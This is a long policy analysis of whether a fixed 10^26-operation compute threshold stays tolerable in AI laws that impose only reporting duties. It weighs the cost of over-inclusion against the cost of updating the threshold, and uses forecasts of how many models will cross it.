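# Fixed Compute Thresholds for AI Reporting Laws: Does a Light Duty Make Over-Inclusion Tolerable?

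## Compute thresholds and the duties attached to them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation set by law. An AI model trained with more than that amount is a covered model, and its developer owes whatever duties the law attaches. In the United States, the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden used that figure in a 2023 executive order, and several state legislatures have since copied it.

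The compute threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, so more models pass it every year. One defence of such laws is that covering a few models too many does little harm if developers only have to file reports, which is far less of a burden than obtaining a licence or adopting prescribed safeguards.

### What the number counts

A computer trains a model by running through data and adjusting the model's internal values, called parameters, a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which the law firm Cravath defines as a basic calculation between two numbers. American laws also count integer operations, so a change in the number format that chips use doesn't affect the count.

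Training compute is a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* mistakenly gives the American threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", when it is 10^26 operations in total.

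The total number of training operations can be estimated from the hardware or from the model's design and the amount of training data. For the hardware method, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips running for a year. A real run needs more because chips seldom work at their rated peak. For the second method, a common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens.

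Researchers and lawmakers disagree about which computing should count toward the total. Developers first train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it in smaller ones, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Counting it would also require everyone who adapts a model to measure again. However, a recital of the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The choice matters more now because the 1% figure dates from mid-2024, and developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement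 learning.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply to a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of the open model Qwen. If the compute used in the original training counts toward the threshold, Airbnb might technically become a "frontier developer" by tuning a customer-service bot. If it does not count, a company could release a near-frontier product and have almost no duties under the law.

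### Why lawmakers chose it

Training compute is loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler describe these relationships and note that none is perfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but they defend using it on practical grounds.

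The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, or count its users, but a developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run knows fairly well how many operations it will take. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle, because the cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or data.

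Outsiders without those records estimate compute much less accurately. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of published models, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but labels the estimate "speculative" and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The American threshold falls in the middle of that range. An external check therefore works only if the agency has access to the developer's or the cloud provider's records.

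Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold lets lawmakers spare universities and start-ups without naming them. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and a run of 10^25 about $7 million. They counted only the chips for the final run, at a rental price they call optimistic. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, used rounder figures of $100 million and $10 million. He thought very few American companies had spent the larger sum on one run, while many companies, some of them European, had spent more than the smaller. A fixed threshold becomes less effective at sparing smaller developers over time, because the cost of reaching it falls. According to research that Heim and Koessler cite, the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years.

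### What a developer owes

Two laws with the same threshold can impose very different burdens, depending on what the developer has to do and whether it has to wait for anyone before it trains or releases a model.

Under a duty to report, the developer sends information to an agency and carries on with its work. Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), for example, required companies to tell the federal government about training runs under way or planned, about who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they guarded them, and about the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Public disclosure requires similar work, but the developer publishes the information. California's SB 53 has both duties. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's disclosure rules prescribe no particular standards and require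 only that the developer explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk. A law that contains these duties and nothing heavier imposes a reporting-only duty.

A safety mandate prescribes what the developer must do about the risk itself. The California Legislature considered one in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. One draft would have required a developer to be able to shut a covered model down completely before starting to train it, but the developer would not have needed anyone's approval. Under licensing, a developer also needs an agency's approval before it can train or release a model. The current federal policy, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, instead invites developers to a voluntary review before release. It selects models by their ability in cyber operations and sets no compute threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced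 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing or required preclearance.

Some of these reporting duties can involve more than filing a report. Biden's order did not require anyone to run red-team tests, but Heim and Koessler expected the duty to report results to push companies strongly towards running them, because a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to comply with the safety framework they publish, though they decide what it contains.

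### Two ways to misplace the line

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does require. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature stated that its purpose was to follow the risks of "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

Grok-3 is now an example of over-inclusion when measured against that purpose. xAI released it in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in the institute's dataset with an estimated training compute above 10^26. Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven frontier models as of May 2026, and xAI's entry is Grok 4.3. Grok-3 is still above the threshold because its training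 compute is fixed.

A fixed threshold can also miss a frontier model, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows. Anthropic released it in the same month as Grok-3, and it was among the most capable models then on the market. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.4 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. The estimate is imprecise, but only the very top of its range reaches 10^26. A law with that threshold, had it been in force, would have covered Grok-3 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This matters even if neither model is dangerous, because the stated aim is to watch the frontier and both models were on it.

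Under-inclusion also gets worse with time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms contributed as much as doubling training compute about every nine months. Developers can also distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it, which keeps much of its ability at a fraction of the compute. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more outdated models while missing more and more capable ones.

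A light duty reduces the burden of needless reports, but it doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The developer of a dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations files no report. California's legislators knew of this gap. They found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and left the matter to later legislation. Until then, SB 53 only encourages developers to report safety incidents that involve models below the threshold. A light duty could help indirectly by making a lower threshold easier to accept, but only if somebody then lowers it.

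### Where 10^26 came from

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that would trigger the reporting duties. Until the Secretary did so, the threshold was 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how statutes and agencies might define the term, calls the 10^26 figure a "placeholder".

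At the time, the order's threshold sat above every known model. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could find no model officially reported to have reached it, and they read the order as aimed at models beyond the frontier of the day. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether the government would update the figure to keep it there. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, defended the same number that summer in a letter that ABC News quotes, saying it would exclude many models that, on the evidence then available, lacked the ability to cause critical harm. That was a sensible reason for the threshold in 2024, but it rests on what testers knew about that year's models. It doesn't help determine where the threshold should be once developers have trained and tested dozens of larger ones.

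The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but did not finalize it. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order. Days later, in a further order in the Federal Register (2025), he told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions they had taken under it that conflicted with his new policy. Grok-3 came out the next month. The federal duty had also covered planned and ongoing training, so some developers may have had to report before the revocation, but no publicly known model exceeded the threshold while the order was in force.

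Later legislation kept the order's number but mostly dropped the instruction to update it. The last version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rulemaking, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the law that Newsom signed in September 2025 does not. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027, and send its recommendations to the Legislature, which alone can change the figure. Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York, Illinois and the drafters of a bill in the House of Representatives have adopted California's threshold. The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10^25, and the European Commission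 can amend it without new legislation. A witness before Canada's parliament, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, had urged lawmakers to leave the number to regulators: "Don't enshrine that into law, because it will change quickly."

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a threshold set at the frontier would be one-tenth of the frontier level in about seventeen months. The largest training run Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Epoch projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030.

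Whether a light duty makes up for a fixed threshold depends on how much work the duty creates and whether it stays light. Suppose a state wants to monitor the five most advanced models, but its threshold catches forty. If the developers of the other thirty-five each submit a short form that an official can skim and file, the extra reports are a small burden for a rule that everyone can understand. The burden is greater than it appeared when the law passed if the forms take months to prepare, if they make the five important reports hard to find, or if a later legislature uses the same threshold to require a licence.

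## Why a cheaper duty can tolerate a cruder threshold

When a law covers a model by mistake, the mistake costs whatever the duty costs. A developer that has to report on an outdated model loses the time its staff spend on the report. A developer that has to wait for a licence has a finished product earning nothing until the agency answers. The case for leaving 10^26 alone in a reporting law builds on that difference. It has five premises:

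1. Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that the purpose of the law does not require it to cover.
2. Each of those models costs its developer and the agency something, and a report costs them far less than a licence or a safety mandate would.
3. Keeping the threshold current also costs something, whether the duty is light or heavy.
4. Lawmakers should leave a crude rule alone as long as its errors cost less than correcting them would.
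5. Under a reporting-only duty the errors do cost less than the corrections, and they will go on costing less.

The conclusion is that a fixed threshold is tolerable in a reporting law, even if it would be intolerable in a licensing law.

The first two premises are enough to support the weaker conclusion that excess coverage matters less under a reporting duty than under licensing, which few people would dispute. But the smaller burden could still be large. To conclude that excess coverage does not matter, the argument needs the fifth premise, which is a forecast.

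### Who argues for it

This argument combines points from several writers, and Heim and Koessler come closest to making all of it. They write that cruder proxies for risk "should be combined with less costly and less definitive requirements", and that the threshold should be higher when the requirements are stricter. They see a compute threshold as a first filter that identifies models for closer study but doesn't determine what their developers must do about any danger. They compare it to how the Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk. The agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and does a thorough assessment only if it does.

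*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, and lists the cost of compliance among the factors that should determine its level. Under one proposal it describes, the draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, developers of models with less training compute would register them and run benchmark tests, while developers of models with the most would need a safety plan and a permit.

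The most direct argument from a light burden is in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay the AI newsletter Transformer published the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The essay argues that the "key advantage of this approach is its light-touch." The alternative, according to the essay, is to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which would ruin many start-ups.

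None of these writers defends a fixed number, though. Heim and Koessler want regulators to re-examine the threshold at least every couple of months, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls for a mechanism to update it, and Transformer assumes a threshold that "slowly rises over time". The duties they propose are also heavier than reporting. Transformer would require developers to test every covered model for abilities such as helping to build a bioweapon, which makes its proposal a safety mandate. That regime is light because only a handful of companies have to comply. A reporting law with a fixed threshold would instead have to keep the duty so cheap that the number of companies hardly matters. The filter literature supports linking crude proxies to cheap duties, but not letting the number of covered models grow.

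### How lawyers think about crude rules

The reasoning is much older than AI regulation. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner argued in 1974 that the right precision for a legal rule depends on weighing the harm done by misclassified cases against the expense of a more exact rule. Diver developed the idea in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), with an example that fits compute thresholds well.

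American aviation rules at the time barred anyone aged sixty or older from flying a commercial airliner. Diver imagines a policymaker who wants each pilot to retire once the expected cost of the accidents that pilot might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The policymaker can write "no one over sixty", "no one who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", or a set of tables that combine factors such as age, flying hours, blood pressure and eyesight. Diver judges the drafts by their transparency (whether the words have a clear and accepted meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply the rule without much effort) and congruence (whether the results match the policy).

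The age limit is completely clear, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let others fly who should stop. People will interpret "unreasonable risk" very differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use. Exceptions don't easily solve the problem either, because if the rule lets especially robust sixty-year-olds continue, somebody has to define "robust" and faces the same choice again.

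A compute threshold, like the aviation rule that bars pilots from flying after sixty, uses a simple number to stand in for risk. A vaguer AI law would cover any model that "poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe", and a more detailed one would set out a schedule of capability tests. Diver chooses among such drafts by estimating the social costs and benefits of each and taking the one with the greatest net benefit. That calculation includes what the rule does to those who cross the line. If the aviation rule had only required pilots over sixty to send in a medical form each year, the age limit would be just as crude, but a fit pilot would spend an afternoon on paperwork and could keep flying.

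Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separated the question of when a law gets its content from the question of how detailed it is, which people often confuse. A rule gets its content before people act, while a general standard gets it afterwards, when a court or an agency applies it. A threshold of 10^26 operations is an extremely simple rule, and its excess coverage comes from that simplicity. A legislature could therefore add a second condition to cover fewer models needlessly, and developers would still know in advance whether the law applied to them.

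### The inequality

The trade-off fits on one line. For a given year, let S be the number of excess models, c the cost to a developer of reporting on one of them, and a the cost to the agency of handling that report. Let U be the cost of keeping the threshold current for the year. The fixed threshold is tolerable while

S(c + a) < U

Dividing both sides by c + a shows that updating the threshold becomes worthwhile once S exceeds U/(c + a). A cheap duty makes c + a small, so the law can cover many excess models before the threshold is worth updating.

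The left side slightly overstates the savings, because an updated threshold would still cover some models needlessly. S should count only the needlessly covered models that an update would remove. The formula also omits dangerous models below the threshold, which are a separate reason to update no matter how little the reports cost.

U can be large. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how a federal agency changes a regulatory definition. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them, publishes a final version and then generally waits another 30 to 60 days. Reaching the final version takes several months to several years. If the rule is economically significant, a White House office reviews it first, which typically adds several months. Opponents can then sue. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer have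 to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so a revision is vulnerable to challenge unless the legislature clearly authorised it.

Congress can shorten the procedure by statute, and an agency can skip parts of it for good cause, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on selling advanced chips to China. But monthly or even yearly revisions, like those Heim and Koessler have in mind, don't fit the ordinary process. Where a statute sets the number, as California's SB 53 does, U includes the effort of passing a bill.

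U includes the dispute over whether to raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to do either. Developers can reach a given capability with less compute, which favors lowering the threshold. But smaller companies and academics can then reach that capability too, and a lower threshold would burden them, which favors raising it. Each revision reopens the dispute, and the old threshold stays in force until somebody settles it.

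American export controls on supercomputers attached a heavy duty to a crude threshold. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second, and ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid harming American computer makers. Companies lost foreign sales when the controls covered too many machines, which kept the government under pressure to revise the limit. That pressure would probably have been much weaker if exporters had only had to file a report. The measure itself later became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, so even repeated updates could not fix a threshold based on the wrong quantity.

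### Twenty excess models under two duties

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 excess models pass the threshold in a year. Under a reporting duty, each report costs the developer and the agency a combined $50,000. Under licensing, each developer has spent $100 million on a training run, pays 10% a year for capital, and must wait 60 days before release. The wait costs $100 million × 10% × 60/365, or about $1.6 million per model. Suppose also that keeping the threshold current costs $5 million a year.

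| | Report | 60-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per excess model | $50,000 | about $1.6 million |
| Cost of twenty excess models | $1 million | about $33 million |
| Excess models at which updating pays for itself | 100 | about 3 |

On these numbers, the reporting law should keep its fixed threshold, but the licensing law should not. The licensing figure also leaves out lost sales. If a model stays competitive for a year, a 60-day wait takes up about a sixth of the time its developer has to sell it. If the law required the licence before training instead of before release, the developer would not yet have spent the $100 million, but it might be paying for idle reserved chips.

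The reporting result is sensitive to the assumptions. If each report costs $250,000, updating the threshold pays for itself at twenty excess models instead of a hundred. Growth could also make updating worthwhile, but more slowly. If the number of excess models started at twenty and doubled every year, it would pass a hundred within three years.

The cost gap between the two duties also narrows over time. The price of computing keeps falling, so the models that an old threshold needlessly covers tend to be the cheaper ones. Once a run above 10^26 costs $10 million, a 60-day wait costs about $164,000 in capital, a little over three times the cost of the report, which takes roughly as much work however cheap the training was. A report that would have been a negligible expense for xAI in 2025 could be a noticeable one for a small developer in 2030.

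### Where the premises can fail

The inequality treats c and a as constants, but both can rise. Lawmakers can add questions that make reports longer, which raises c. The agency's cost per report can rise with the number of reports, because officials have to search through more of them to find the few that matter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a warning by Egan and Heim that a threshold low enough to monitor every model would collect "too much information to be useful". If a grows as S grows, the left side rises faster than the number of models, and the break-even point comes sooner than a calculation with today's costs suggests.

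The argument for tolerating a cruder threshold also depends on the duty remaining a report. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a legislature attaches the 60-day licence, which costs about $1.6 million per model, to the same threshold. The expected cost is then about $80,000 per model, more than the $50,000 cost of the report, so even a modest risk of reuse can outweigh all the costs included in the argument.

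On the other side of the inequality, U is probably lower for light duties than the third premise allows. Companies spend on lobbying and lawsuits in proportion to what they stand to lose, and a developer facing a $50,000 report has little reason to fight over the threshold. The procedural steps cost the same for light and heavy duties, but light duties should provoke much less conflict. U should also be the cost of the cheapest way to reduce excess coverage. If a formula in the statute or a simple exemption would be enough, comparing the fixed threshold with a full rulemaking makes the fixed threshold look better than it is.

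A reporting-only law also lacks a second stage of assessment, which helps make crude filters acceptable elsewhere. In the Environmental Protection Agency's two-stage assessment, a site that looks suspicious at the first stage can turn out to be harmless at the second. Heim and Koessler want the same for AI, so that a developer could drop precautions once evaluations showed that its model didn't need them. Under a reporting-only law, a model that has crossed the threshold stays covered, and its developer must keep meeting the law's requirements.

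### Reports on ordinary models

A defender of the fixed threshold can argue that reports on excess models, which the calculation so far has counted as pure waste, have some value as a baseline. An agency that reads only about the five most advanced models has nothing to compare them with, so it can't easily tell whether a worrying test result is new or has been common for a year. Heim and Koessler argue similarly that developers may say a model at or just below the frontier has no dangerous capabilities, but governments may want to check, and some uncertainty remains about what even the lesser models can do.

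Chemical regulation works partly this way. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance not on the list counts as new and needs approval.

If each report is worth b to the agency, the condition becomes S(c + a − b) < U, and a large enough b would justify any amount of extra coverage. But b is likely to fall quickly as reports accumulate. Officials can learn what a generation of models can do from the first few reports, and they would learn very little from the thirtieth. An agency could get most of the benefit from a sample. The baseline argument also changes the law's purpose. California's legislature wrote SB 53 to follow the most advanced systems. Surveying ordinary models is a different project, and anyone proposing it would have to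 justify setting the threshold at 10^26 rather than lower.

### Is compute too poor a proxy for any duty?

A more basic objection is that training compute is too weak an indicator of risk to trigger even a report. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from Cohere, a company that develops language models, makes this case, drawing on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then headed Cohere's research group. The paper accepts thresholds in other fields, such as those for low birth weight in medicine or for the risk of collision between aircraft and obstacles near airports, because what they measure has a clear and well-documented relation to harm. It argues that for AI, this relation fails at two points.

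First, a model's capability depends on more than its training compute. Developers can also improve a model by cleaning its training data, changing its architecture or refining it after the main training run. Heim and Koessler accept much of this and cite research in which improvements after pre-training raised capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have, while using little extra compute. Cohere also lists small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it considers only parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of training text.

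Second, capability does not determine risk. The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on who uses it, what it has access to and how well its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. Heim and Koessler concede this too, and add that risk depends on how well society can defend itself. But they argue that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They think a crude measure can be good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look, even if it would be a bad way to decide what to do about them. They also doubt that refinement after training lets a model overtake rivals that had many times more compute, since the rivals can use the same techniques.

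That reply works better for large differences in compute than for small ones. Transformer wrote in late 2024 that frontier language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. A few months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the frontier with an estimated training compute well below Grok-3's. A threshold can separate frontier models from a university's experiments even if it can't separate two leading models released in the same month.

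A light duty doesn't answer Cohere's objection, which is mostly about what the reports are worth. If compute gave regulators no information about risk, a reporting law based on it would select models no better than chance. Most of the dangerous models would go unreported, even if the reports cost little. A light duty helps only when the threshold is crude but informative. On the evidence, compute fits that description, though less well each year as algorithms improve.

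In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published by Hyperdimensional in 2024, technology policy writer Dean Ball criticized the incentives that thresholds create. American banking law regulates banks partly by size, but banks generally want to grow. Ball argued that developers already want to cut their compute expenses, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. He saw two options for lawmakers. They could keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, but it would then apply only to the largest companies, which he thought were already testing their models seriously. Or they could leave it around 10^26, and much of the industry would eventually come under government oversight at what he called "huge costs".

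Ball's second option is the fixed threshold, and whether its costs would be huge depends on the duty. He made an exception for reporting requirements, which he wrote could still apply at "frontier compute" levels to give policymakers some peace of mind. In the same essay he warned that today's frontier compute will soon be outdated. His exception therefore seems to be for reports from whoever is at the frontier at the time, and a number fixed in 2023 identifies those developers less and less well. Cohere likewise asked for "dynamic rather than static thresholds". Those who think compute is a useful filter and those who think it is a poor one were all writing before any publicly known model had passed 10^26, and neither group recommended leaving the threshold unchanged.

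## How many models a fixed 10^26 threshold covers over time

Two forecasts from spring 2025, one by Kumar and Manning and one by Epoch AI, estimate how quickly the number of models above 10^26 will grow. They use the same historical data but different methods, and both project that each year will add more models than the year before.

### The Kumar and Manning forecast

Kumar and Manning start with the total computing power used for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They split each year's total between training and other uses, such as running finished models for customers. They then divide the training share among runs of different sizes and count the runs above a given threshold.

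Suppose developers use 10^28 operations for training in a year, and a fifth of that goes to runs of about 2 × 10^26 each. That is enough for ten such runs, all above the threshold. Growth in total compute raises the count because developers can do more runs, and because they use some of the added compute to make each run larger, which puts more runs over the threshold.

The inputs are uncertain, so the forecast gives a range for each year as well as a median:

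| End of year | Total models above 10^26 (median) | 90% interval | Added that year (difference between medians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 3–11 | 7 |
| 2026 | 24 | 12–38 | 17 |
| 2027 | 47 | 27–81 | 23 |
| 2028 | 81 | 45–148 | 34 |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against data from 2020 to 2023. This is a fairly weak test, because those years are part of the 2017–2023 record they worked from, and no known model had passed 10^26 by then. Epoch AI tested its own method more strictly by withholding later data. Using data only up to 2022, it predicted how many new models in 2024 would exceed each of four high thresholds and was off by five models on average. Using data only up to 2019, it was off by 8.5.

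### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from how much the developer spends on chips, how much computing a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many models cluster near the top. The number of models released each year grows by 18%.

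Epoch's median forecast is about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. The Kumar and Manning figure to compare with Epoch's 80 is 47, for the end of 2027, rather than 81, which is for the end of 2028. The two forecasts are close through 2026, and then Epoch's count grows much faster.

Epoch also ran a conservative scenario, in which spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the frontier. Even then, Epoch projects 61 models above 10^26 by 2030, compared with 528 in the aggressive scenario.

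More recent data suggest that Kumar and Manning's growth rate may be too high. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. After three years of 2.6-fold annual growth, the world would have about a quarter as much computing capacity as it would with 4.1-fold growth. But the largest developers have expanded faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If the leading companies keep growing faster than the industry, there could be fewer covered models than Kumar and Manning expect, and a larger share of them would come from the same few companies.

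### Models missing from the data

Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. Epoch knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 operations, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. The forecasting data therefore contained about a quarter of the known models at that level.

The gap is small near the frontier, where almost every model a company announces is notable, but it could grow as 10^26 falls behind the frontier. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2028 will use about a thousand times the threshold. If a count of 81 models were then a fourfold undercount, the true number would be more than 300.

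That is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI also counts a model as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop. A run of 10^23 operations costs far less, but a run of 10^26 will cost more than a million dollars well into the 2030s. Most models above 10^26 should therefore still qualify, provided their developers announce them. Unannounced models don't appear in the data, though a law can still cover them. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model.

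### How many of the covered models are excess

If the law is meant to follow the frontier, it could reasonably cover models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models to meet that cutoff each year from 2025 to 2028. The number hardly changes because the cutoff rises with the largest run, which is the attraction of a frontier-relative threshold.

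By their median estimates, about 34 new models will pass 10^26 operations in 2028. About 15 of those will be near the frontier, which leaves about 19 excess models. The same calculation gives about 8 excess models for 2027 and 2 for 2026. In 2025 the threshold covered too few models instead, with only 7 expected to pass it, about half the number near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, which is below the threshold but more than a tenth of Grok-3's training compute.

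The estimate of 19 is rough. It is the difference between two medians, which need not equal the median difference, because the simulation in the middle for 2027 may not be in the middle for 2028. The intervals are also wide. The one for the total number of models by the end of 2028 runs from 45 to 148.

Epoch AI's projection implies more excess coverage. It projects 155 newly covered models during 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI expects 11 models near the frontier in 2030, with that number growing 11% a year, so about 19 of the 155 would be near the frontier when released. The other 136 would be excess, or about 68 a year.

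These estimates can replace the invented figure of 20 excess models in the earlier cost example. If a report costs $50,000, the break-even point is 100 excess models, and both estimates fall below it. If a report costs $250,000, the break-even point is 20. Kumar and Manning's estimate of 19 for 2028 is just below that, and Epoch's estimate of 68 is more than three times as high.

Both estimates assume that a developer reports on each model once, when it is new. A law that requires yearly reports on every covered model would also include older models. By the end of 2028, about 65 of Kumar and Manning's 81 models would have fallen behind the frontier or never been near it. Developers retire old models, so not all of these would still be in use.

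The estimate also depends on the purpose of the law. If a state wants to follow only the five most advanced new models each year, 29 of the 34 models in 2028 are excess. If it wants to know about every model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, outdated models may belong on the list, and the excess could be close to zero.

The one-tenth test can also miss excess models. Grok-3 is outdated but still passes, because its 4.6 × 10^26 operations are close to the largest known run.

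### The count so far

Epoch AI's latest itemised list, from mid-2025, has 33 models estimated at 10^25 operations or more. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Grok 4, which is not on the list, brings the total to three. That total is at the lower end of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 and well below the 10 that Epoch projected.

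The real number may be higher, because the list gives no compute figure for eight of the 33 models. Four of these are from OpenAI and four from Google, two of the companies most able to afford a training run above 10^26. Epoch included them because their performance and their developers' resources suggest that they passed 10^25, but this evidence doesn't show whether any passed 10^26.

The available figures are also imprecise. Epoch infers training compute from test scores for many closed models, including GPT-4.5. When it tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that factor, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold.

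The problem is worse for 2026. An undated Epoch AI summary still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. On the usual growth trend, somebody should have completed a run by mid-2026 that was five times as large, or about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. Either nobody did, or the developer has not disclosed enough for an estimate.

Some evidence points to a real slowdown. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Companies were short of chips and had found that refining a model after pre-training was a more efficient way to improve it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

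If he is right, excess coverage will arrive later than the forecasts imply. The one-tenth test counts a model as excess only if it used less than a tenth of the largest run's compute, so no model above 10^26 can be excess until the largest run passes 10^27. But You was talking about pre-training, and SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning would total 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

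The forecasts of 24 and 30 models by the end of 2026 therefore can't be checked against public data. A count based on published estimates gives a fairly uninformative minimum.

### From models to companies

Far fewer companies than models will cross the threshold. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them. At that average of 2.75 models per developer, the 81 models Kumar and Manning project by the end of 2028 would come from about 30 companies. The real number is likely to be lower, because the average rises as established developers release more models.

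One large company can produce many covered models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. With 1.7 million of them, the company could complete about 210 such runs a year using all its capacity, or about 21 using a tenth of it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compute thresholds place little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs and each does so only once or twice a year. That is a fair description of the frontier, but the paper assumes that the threshold will rise over time. With a fixed threshold, the same companies would also have to report on smaller models they train for particular customers or products.

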